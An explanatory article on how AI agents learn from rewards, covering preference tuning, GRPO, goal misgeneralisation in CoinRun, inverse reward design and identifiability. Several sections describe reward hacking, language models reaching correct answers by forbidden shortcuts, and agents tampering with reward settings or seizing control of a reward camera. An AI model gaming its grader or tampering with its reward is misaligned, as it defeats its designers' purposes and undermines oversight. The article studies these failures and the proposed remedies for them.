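# Training AI agents on the reasons behind rewards

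## What a reward tells a learner and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Engineers first used the method on games, robots and other control problems. It is now a standard late stage in making large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

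A reward score doesn't show why one attempt did better than another, so training can reinforce behavior that accompanied high scores without causing them. Researchers have tried several ways to supply the reasons. Some treat the score as evidence of what its designers want, or model which features of an outcome produce it. Others attach explanations to the score, or teach a language model in ordinary prose why it should behave as intended.

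The *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose what to do, and is usually a neural network. In a language model, the policy takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The *reward signal* is the number that the training process attaches to the agent's behaviour, and the *grader* is whatever produces that number, such as a suite of software tests, a person with a rating form, or another neural network. The *purpose* of the reward is what the designers wanted when they set up the grader. For example, a company that rewards a coding agent for passing tests wants working software and uses the tests to check for it.

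### How a language model comes to be trained on rewards

Training starts with pretraining, which uses no reward: developers have the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text. All later training is called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's account of failed training runs, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning for form, preference tuning for taste, and reinforcement learning, with rewards computed by a program, for judgment.

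Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. Developers collect examples of good responses and train the network to reproduce them. There is still no reward.

Preference tuning brings one in. In the usual recipe, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt and people rank or compare them. Developers then train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. The standard formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

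P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, a person is predicted to choose either with even odds. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Once the reward model is trained, the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the scores to update the policy, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

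A human comparison contributes very little information to this process. A rater may prefer answer A because it is correct, but if A is also longer and more polite, the dataset still records only the choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a simple comparison may not even show how strong the preference was. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model, as the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. This simplifies training, but it uses the same kind of pairs, which leave out the rater's reasons.

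The people whose preferences the reward model predicts may also have no connection with the project. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, uses an existing, openly available reward model to score the policy's answers. It also subtracts a penalty from the score of an over-long answer when that score is positive. Designers add such penalties because a policy that can raise its score by writing more will tend to do so, whether or not anyone wants a longer answer.

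The third approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned judge with an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the reference or the code passes its tests. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 used this method in the last stage of its training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in their data had an unambiguous check, so they could avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". For the many tasks without such a check, developers increasingly write a rubric for each prompt and have another model mark the answer against it, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

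### One update, worked through

A much-used algorithm for this last stage is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it for a mathematics model, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes its attraction as cost: it does without the extra network that older methods needed to estimate how good a situation is. Instead, the policy answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares the answers with each other. In the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out,

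advantage = (this answer's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model gives four answers to the question of how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. In the first, it factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies 4 by 3 by 2, and gets 24. In the second, it writes that numbers like this tend to have about two dozen divisors and answers 24. Its third and fourth answers are 20 and 18. A checker compares each final number with the reference, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

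The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the first two answers and lowers it for the last two. A clipping rule limits the benefit of moving any single token's probability away from its old value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *Klear-Reasoner*'s version also averages over the answer's length, so the algorithm reinforces the derivation and the guess equally.

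Over thousands of questions, the factorising method keeps earning rewards and the vague remark mostly does not, so training should favour the method in the end. But a shortcut that works reliably earns +1 as regularly as the sound method does. Lucky guesses can also get too much weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the one correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73. A lucky guess on a problem the model cannot otherwise solve therefore gets more reinforcement than a proper derivation on a problem it solves half the time. If all four answers earn 1, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing about which of them was sound.

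In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions that eleven language models wrote to contest-level and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a correct solution as a hack if, at an essential step, it replaced the reasoning the problem was meant to test with search, guessing or recall. Hacks made up between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of a model's correct solutions. Shortcuts were more common on harder material, making up 2.2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on textbook problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

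One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, roughly 200,162, and tried primes near there until it found six that worked. This is a good method for someone who just needs the primes, but not for an examiner who wanted to see number theory. Whether it counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the problem, which nobody can tell from the final answer.

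The measured shortcut rates are rough estimates. A panel of language models judged the solutions, and on 300 that human experts had labelled, it missed 40 of 103 confirmed shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumber the false alarms. The difference is small and could reverse on material where shortcuts are rare, although a separate correction they ran with an earlier judge also raised the estimates. In a more persuasive second experiment, they told three strong models that shortcuts would not count and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest wording, reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% and refusals rose from zero to 22.5%. The share of answers both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

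Ren and colleagues conjecture that models do this because of the reward used in training. If training rewards only a matching final answer, guessing and checking is always a better strategy than giving up. They trained no model to test this, and their comparison of successive versions doesn't settle it either. Shortcuts became rarer from version to version in the GPT and Gemini lines, but in the Claude Opus line they fell to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. The versions also differ in much besides their rewards.

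### CoinRun

The classic demonstration that training can teach the wrong thing predates these models and is much simpler. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places.

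The agents still jumped the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct throughout training, since the agents earned it by reaching the coin. But on every training level, running right had also taken them to the coin, and they had learned to run right.

To find out what the policy had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. The same reward signal had also trained a second network, the critic, to estimate how promising a situation was, and the critic had learned a different error. It gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference.

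In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but as if it were maximising a different reward. Its capability distinguishes this failure from an ordinary breakdown. One formal test compares how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of goal-pursuing agents and under a mixture of arbitrary policies. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it walked reliably to the goal's old position. A policy that had memorised its route, and stumbled when it started from a different place, scored 0.07. The computation becomes intractable for anything much larger than a grid.

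Later work supports the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment, and *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained in the standard way collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Coins often lie in the path of an agent running right, and the small difference may come from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive. An agent can therefore get a middling score while ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in this game.

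The researchers expected agents to prefer a proxy that is simpler to learn than the intended goal, or one that they achieve more often along the way. In a maze that illustrates the second kind, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. Keys were scarce in training, and the agent learned to hoard them. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. In another maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line, so the rewards did not show whether colour or shape mattered. When the test offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, by the researchers' count.

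### A large red box and a small blue one

An even simpler case has the same structure. In every training round, a robot chooses between a large red box and a small blue one. It earns 1 for picking the large red box and 0 for picking the small blue one, and it soon picks the large red box every time. If it then has to choose between a small red box and a large blue one, its past rewards don't determine which it should pick, because they could have been for size or for color.

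A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Here the variables are the size of the chosen box, its colour, and the reward. Arrows could run to the reward from size alone, from colour alone, or from both. Size and colour never varied separately in the training rounds, so all three graphs fit those rounds perfectly and the learner cannot tell from them which is correct.

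If the first graph is the true one, colour is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it accompanies reward in the training data but is not a reason for it. According to *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward function that relies on such features is brittle, since the correlation may break down in a new situation. Whether colour is spurious depends on how the reward works, and a learner can't find this out by observing only large red boxes.

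An *intervention*, which means setting one variable from outside and observing what changes as a result, can show whether the reward depends on the box's colour. Someone paints the large box blue without changing its size, has the robot pick it up, and sees whether the reward still arrives. Waiting for a large blue box to turn up gives weaker evidence, because whatever made it blue may have changed something else too. The supplier might use blue for fragile goods, for example. Mathematical results establish when a given kind of data can distinguish between causal graphs.

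Reward models have the same problem, and testing them on new comparisons can fail to reveal it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports simulated control tasks where a reward model accurately predicted preferences on comparisons it had never seen. Policies trained against it still did very badly by the true reward, whether the dataset was small or large, and the reward model scored those bad policies above good ones. The new comparisons presumably contained the same coincidences as the training comparisons, so the model could pass the test by learning those coincidences.

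Even if the box's size is what earns the robot its reward, "Why did it get the reward?" has more than one true answer. Suppose the robot works in a warehouse whose owners want to move as many goods per trip as possible, and the grader is a camera with a program that gives a reward of 1 when the box in the robot's grip covers enough of the picture. One answer is that the box was large, which is the feature of the outcome that earned the reward. Another is that large boxes hold more goods, which serves the designers' purpose. A third is that enough pixels in the picture belonged to the box, which is how the grader works.

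In training, these answers all lead to the same behavior, but they differ when the robot is given a large empty box. A robot that has learned to fetch large boxes will carry it and collect the reward without moving any goods. If a small box held close to the lens also fills the picture, a robot that has learned to fill the picture can earn full reward without touching a large box again. Obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose is called *reward hacking*.

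Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on, whereas an agent exploiting a badly specified reward scores well. The score of the robot that learned "red" drops the first time the colours swap, so anyone still computing the reward can see the failure. The robots that carry empty boxes or fool the camera keep scoring well, and someone has to inspect the goods to detect the problem.

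The same split is measurable in language models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares the training grader with a stronger panel that applies the same rubric, which exposes answers the grader passed by mistake. It then compares strong judges who have the rubric with strong judges who do not. If the judges with the rubric prefer an answer that the others find worse overall, the grader has applied the criteria properly, but the criteria do not capture overall quality.

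### Does the reward become the goal?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in an influential 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that an agent trained on reward need not end up with reward as its goal. The reward arrives after the behaviour and changes the network's weights, making whatever computation led to the behaviour more likely to run again. If the robot's network computed "large thing on the left, reach left", the update strengthens that computation. If no representation of reward played a part in the choice, the update had none to strengthen.

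Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Training builds habits of spotting rubbish and binning it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no existing reason to press it. A robot that cares about tidiness has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it out of caring. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward with the task undone to getting the task done without reward.

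Turner accepts that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but he argues that this doesn't show that the agents want reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever always goes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal, and reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things.

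The main objection is to the word "always". Real graders make mistakes, and when they do, doing the task is no longer the same as earning the reward. A policy that understands its situation well enough to choose whatever the grader will accept earns at least as much as one that just does the task, and strictly more wherever the two differ. Gradient-based training favours policies that earn more, so it should drift towards the first kind. The four answers about 360 are an ordinary example, in which a policy that guesses sometimes gets 1 and a policy that admits it cannot find the number gets 0. Whether training drifts this way therefore depends largely on how often the grader errs during training and whether the policy ever tries the behaviour that would exploit the error.

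Turner's case is also narrower than its title suggests. In a note added in 2023, he limited it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without planning through a model of the world. He also acknowledged in the original essay that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. That gap matters more now because such a model has read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its first update, so training may already have thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner has since conceded this point, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a model into a reward optimiser on its own. He now takes more seriously the possibility of *reward-seeking*, which means choosing behaviour according to what one believes the grader rewards. In the box experiment, a reward-seeking robot would pick the large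 red box in every training round, just as robots that had learned "large" or "red" would.

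## Treating the reward as evidence of what its designers want

An agent can maximise its reward signal, or it can use the signal to infer what its designers want and pursue that. In the warehouse, the first kind of robot gets more reward by holding a small box close to the camera, while the second kind learns from the trick only that the camera can give a misleading reading. The forum commenter paul_dfr calls the first interpretation of reward "constitutive", because the signal is what the agent values, and the second "evidential".

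Treating the reward as evidence goes back at least to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview by Demski and Garrabrant, explains the idea with a reward button. An agent that maximises button presses does best by seizing the button, and it will work against each safeguard in turn. Dewey's agent instead scores imagined futures with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a value, so seizing the button gains it nothing. The agent can still learn, because its designers specify in advance which utility functions are plausible and what would count as evidence for each. However, an agent that learns its values from people might still drug them to make its job easier.

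An agent could also fool its own senses. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he gives the example of his dogs. He judges how they are doing by a mental picture built from observation, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the picture false. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) brought back the reward signal, describing an agent that uses rewards to infer an unknown true utility function. Wireheading means an agent taking control of its own reward.

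### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to reward functions that engineers write by hand. In its example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She pictures lawns and dirt paths and writes a reward function that works well there. When the robot encounters lava, her reward function gives the lava a value that Alice never chose.

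The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward function if it leads to behaviour she would really approve of *in the training environment*. Her choice therefore carries no information about situations she did not have in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to hearing "some of the apples are red" and concluding that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. In symbols, the robot's belief about the true reward is

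P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true reward, with one weight for each feature such as grass or lava, and P(w) is how plausible it was before the robot saw the written reward. φ counts how much of each feature the robot meets in training if it follows the written reward, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. β is how good a reward designer the robot assumes Alice is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she might have written. Dividing by it stops a candidate from seeming more likely just because it gives all behaviour a high score.

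Suppose the training map has two routes, one over four dirt squares and a shorter one over two grass squares. Alice's reward is −1 per dirt square, −4 per grass square and, by default, 0 for lava, so a robot that follows it takes the dirt route. Suppose also that β is 1 and that Alice could have written only one other reward function, which would lead the robot over grass. The robot starts with four equally plausible candidates for what she wants.

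| True reward per square (dirt, grass, lava) | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance that Alice writes the "dirt" reward | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −4, 0 | −4 | −8 | 98% | 32% |
| −1, −4, −10 | −4 | −8 | 98% | 32% |
| −1, −4, +10 | −4 | −8 | 98% | 32% |
| −1, −1, 0 | −4 | −2 | 12% | 4% |

The 98% is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸). The robot has learned that Alice dislikes grass, because the candidate that treats grass like dirt has dropped to 4%. It has learned nothing about lava, because the first three candidates differ only in how they treat lava and the training map had no lava.

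If three lava squares lie between the robot and the target, and the detour crosses eight dirt squares, a robot that takes Alice's reward literally scores the lava route at 0 and the detour at −8, so it drives through the lava. Being uncertain about lava's value doesn't change that choice if the robot averages the candidates, because +10 and −10 average to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each route by its score under the worst candidate. The lava route then scores −30, and the robot takes the detour.

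This caution depends heavily on the list of candidates. If the detour were 31 squares long, the same robot would drive through the lava, and if no candidate penalised lava, it would have no reason to avoid it. The rule also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions.

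*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives another reason for an agent not to infer a purpose once and then maximise the average of its guesses. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent maximising a fixed reward over outcomes tends towards catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An agent that averages its guesses in this way is still maximising a fixed reward, so the result seems to apply to it.

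The experiments used a grid called Lavaland, whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and whose test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than those that took the reward literally. In one version, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but at test time one sensor's readings for lava matched grass and the other's matched the target. The ambiguity is the same as in the large red box example, with sensors in place of size and colour. The robot treated both explanations of the reward as possible and went to the target on which the sensors agreed.

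A harder version had no lava detector, only 50 raw numbers describing each square. The method still worked when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward depended on those labels. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and also work out how unsure of that sum to be. Finding that sum is much easier when Alice's reward is already a weighted sum of the raw numbers. The method also needs one of the rewards it considers to be close to the true one. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would match what Alice wants.

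Even a correct set of weights would show only that Alice dislikes grass, not why. She might be protecting a new lawn or the robot's wheels, and these reasons call for different behaviour on artificial turf. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people value many things only because they expect them to lead to something else. It concludes that value learning has to represent both which outcomes people value and why.

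### Rocks, diamonds and two ways to tamper

Alice finishes writing her reward before the robot sets out, but many agents get rewards and corrections while they act, and may be able to affect both. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* using *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs where some variables are the agent's decisions and others are the rewards it maximises. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable, and so have an incentive to influence it, only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has an incentive.

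Their running example is a gridworld, a simple simulated board, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in the goal area. In one version, the program starts out wrongly rewarding rocks, and a user standing on the board will correct it if the agent comes by. Two other squares hold the reward settings. Stepping on one flips the value of a rock between −1 and +1, and the other does the same for diamonds. The agent's action can then reach its reward by two paths:

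- action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward
- action → reward settings → reward

The designers intended only the first. An agent that maximises reward also uses the second, by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. The other kind, input tampering, corrupts the reward program's input but leaves the program unchanged. In a second version of the board, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, and the program gives reward for them.

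One remedy for the first kind, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to have the agent score its plans with the reward settings in force when it chooses. Changing the settings then does not in itself raise a plan's score. But the agent will later act on whatever the settings have become. If its planning takes this into account, it has a reason to keep its present settings, so on the board it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. If it plans as though its present settings will govern everything it does later, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

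The proof for this second agent relies on the assumptions that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the settings. The first assumption fails if others can read the settings, since an agent might then change them to convince people that it will cooperate. For the agent that guards its settings, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the settings contain no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change them just to learn from the user's reaction.

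Another remedy is closer to inverse reward design. The agent maximises the intended reward, which it never observes, and treats the user's corrections as evidence of what that reward is. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible. Its only remaining reason to interfere with the corrections is to make them more informative, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

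This agent needs to know how people's corrections relate to their intentions. It can't learn this from experience because it never sees the true reward, so its designers have to specify it. They commonly assume that people act roughly rationally towards the intended task. That assumption doesn't hold for corrections the agent has itself corrupted, and if it is wrong in other ways, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

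To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can still believe, correctly, that the goal area is empty. The reward program must be able to read those beliefs, and the agent's observations must sometimes show how the task is going. Retraining can change how the agent's model encodes beliefs. If (0.9, 0.1) used to mean 90% confidence in one state and now means 90% confidence in another, the same program will reward the opposite behaviour.

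The reward could instead depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Such a reward function always exists if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, because it can reward the agent for acting in exactly that way. But designers who could specify that way of acting would hardly need to train an agent.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports a test of the first remedy on a similar board, where the agent could push around the words that set the rules. A standard agent quickly learned to change the rules and collect rocks, which were more plentiful. It earned more reward than the agent that used its current settings but did much worse at collecting diamonds, so judging the agents by reward alone would have meant picking the wrong one. None of these remedies shows whether the reward function was right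 in the first place.

### Agents that steer their own learning

If an agent learns its goal while pursuing it, it may do better by learning an easier goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career results, the child still asks her because the total reward is 9 instead of 1.

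Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to learn. They trained agents on a small board with money, a stethoscope and the two parents, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one trial, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent could anticipate this from its training. But its learning rule gave each career a weight of one half until it asked. With those weights, the agent valued going straight for the money at 4.9, so it never asked. It scored −0.1 under the correct reward, when it could have scored 0.9.

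Making a process unriggable, so that no behaviour shifts the expected reward function, does not always stop an agent from manipulating its reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The process is still unriggable, because White and Black each still have a one-half chance of being the side the agent is rewarded for making win. But the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

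The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. Some fact about the environment settles the right reward function, and the agent's experience can only reveal it:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

The sum runs over the possible environments. The agent can act to gather evidence about which environment it is in, but it cannot change which reward function goes with each one. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals their answer without changing it.

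Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by basing it on what the agent would have learned under a fixed default behaviour. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing about theirs by doing so. On the board, the default was to ask the mother, and her answer counted as correct. When every combination of answers was equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but actually earned 2.45 on average. The agent using the default walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

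Making a learning process uninfluenceable makes it less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. Inverse reward design avoids rigging because Alice writes her reward before the robot acts. Asking her follow-up questions would make the robot less timid, but it could make rigging possible again unless the robot treats her answers as evidence about a fixed fact and has the right model of how she answers.

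### The hypothesis that reward is just the number

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent can never learn from rewards alone what they stand for. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between zero and one. A camera reads the display and passes the number to an agent as its reward. Every reward so far fits both the explanation that rewards equal the number on the box and the explanation that they equal the number the camera sees.

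Holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera tests whether the reward depends on the original number or on the number the camera sees. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent concludes that the camera's number determines the reward. To maximise that number for as long as possible, the agent would then have to stop anyone from ever interfering with the camera.

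This is the same kind of test as painting the large box blue. An intervention shows what physically produces the reward, and the last link in the causal chain before the agent will always pass the test, whatever the designers meant. Pressing a button to mark such rewards as mistakes doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can amend its hypothesis to "the number the camera sees, except when someone presses the button".

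Cohen's argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, plans rationally under uncertainty, and sees the value of testing its hypotheses. It also assumes that the agent doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis and that the test would sacrifice little reward. The conclusion that tampering would lead to catastrophe depends on a further assumption, that some course of action would give the agent lasting control.

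Critics mostly dispute the step from understanding reward to pursuing it, for the reasons in Turner's essay. A monk may predict that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it, because he doesn't want to become someone who cares about the drug. Cohen replies that some valuable tasks require an agent to work out what earns reward as it goes, and that better training algorithms will discard policies that don't do this. On this view, an agent that never questions its first guess, like the one in CoinRun, will be less useful as well as less dangerous. He grants that an agent that no longer receives rewards after training may be unable to run the test. The argument may therefore not apply to a language model deployed without a reward signal.

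Designers can build agents that violate the second assumption. Cohen says he has constructed one, and he favours work on pessimistic agents, which judge each plan by the worst of several plausible models of the world. The lava robot treats rewards similarly. The third assumption can also fail. For a chess program, "reward is for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that scores simulated games, so the program would never test the more complex theory.

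An agent that treats reward as evidence can also be built to violate the third assumption. The candidates in Lavaland assign value only to terrain, not to the reward number itself, so no observation could lead the robot to conclude that Alice wants a high number. Cohen's argument applies most strongly to an agent that must work out what its rewards mean from the rewards alone. The designers of a general-purpose agent would need a list of possible purposes broad enough to include the true one and a model of how rewards can mislead, and nobody knows how to write either for the whole world.

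### Do minds already work this way?

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx thinks that people treat reward as evidence. The talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) starts from a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in humans. If reward is the innate signal that sugar or sex sets off, then science and love are only means to more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it. If reward is the achievement of goals such as truth or fairness, one has to explain how people acquired those goals without already having something to aim at.

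He answers that the innate signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares this to sight, where the brain uses a pattern on the retina to work out distance, and represents the distance rather than the pattern. A signal that someone has manufactured is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. Other information can also change the estimate directly, as when someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. An earlier forum post, *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, similarly describes how the pleasure of a first taste of escamoles, an insect dish, leads the eater to believe that escamoles are good.

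The thesis is about how to interpret human motivation, and the talk presents no new experiment, but its formal part is still useful for agents. De Font-Reaulx shows that an ordinary reinforcement learning rule, applied to a small set of situations, converges on the true values despite random errors in the signal, as long as the signal is correct on average at each step. If the error is systematic, as when the true value is healthy eating but the signal is sugar, the rule never converges on the true values, however much data it has. A grader that reliably prefers longer answers makes this systematic kind of error.

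### Beyond small boards

The experiments described here with inverse reward design, current reward settings and uninfluenceable learning all used gridworlds. Inverse reward design is hard to scale because the robot has to solve a planning problem repeatedly to work out how each possible reward would have made it behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest an approximation that needs less computation, in which the robot infers Alice's reward from the training behaviour as if she had demonstrated it herself, but they still call planning the bottleneck. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues left the development and testing of practical, scalable algorithms to future work.

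Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expected that designers could fairly easily convert most agents that plan with a model of the world, so that the agents score imagined futures with their current reward function. They thought agents without such a model might be harder to convert. Language models trained with GRPO and similar methods belong to the harder group, because the network never uses a reward function to evaluate a plan.

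## When the data cannot separate a cause from a correlate

Plentiful, correct feedback can still fail to show what a reward depends on. Designers can check for this before training by asking whether the cause of the reward is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited feedback of the kind available would determine it. If it isn't, the learner has to guess, and more feedback of the same kind will not improve the guess.

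### Dividing the credit between size and colour

The example of the two boxes comes from Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, where a robot arm has to pick a box big enough to store toys. People compare boxes in pairs, and every pair consists of a large red box and a small blue one. Suppose a simple reward model gives a box s points for being large and c points for being red. By the Bradley-Terry formula,

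P(large red over small blue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + c)))

If people pick the large red box 98% of the time, s + c must be about 4, but the comparisons don't determine how to divide those 4 points between size and colour.

| Points for large (s) | Points for red (c) | Large red over small blue | Large blue over small red | Belief after one person picks the large blue box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% | 65% |
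| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 1% |

A million more pairs of the original kind would measure s + c very precisely but give no information about s − c. A comparison between a large blue box and a small red one depends on s − c. If the three divisions start out equally plausible, a single choice of the large blue box nearly rules out colour alone but leaves an even split plausible. Many such choices would show which division is right. If people also pick the large blue box 98% of the time, s + c and s − c are both 4, so s is 4 and c is 0.

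Training on the ambiguous pairs settles on one division of credit between size and colour without warning that the data allow others, and for reasons that may have nothing to do with what people wanted. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero changes each weight in proportion to how much its input differs between the two boxes. If the inputs for size and colour both run from 0 to 1, they get equal weight. If an engineer coded red as 3 instead of 1, colour would contribute nine times as much to the score as size, and the model would give the large blue box only a 4% chance of being preferred to the small red one.

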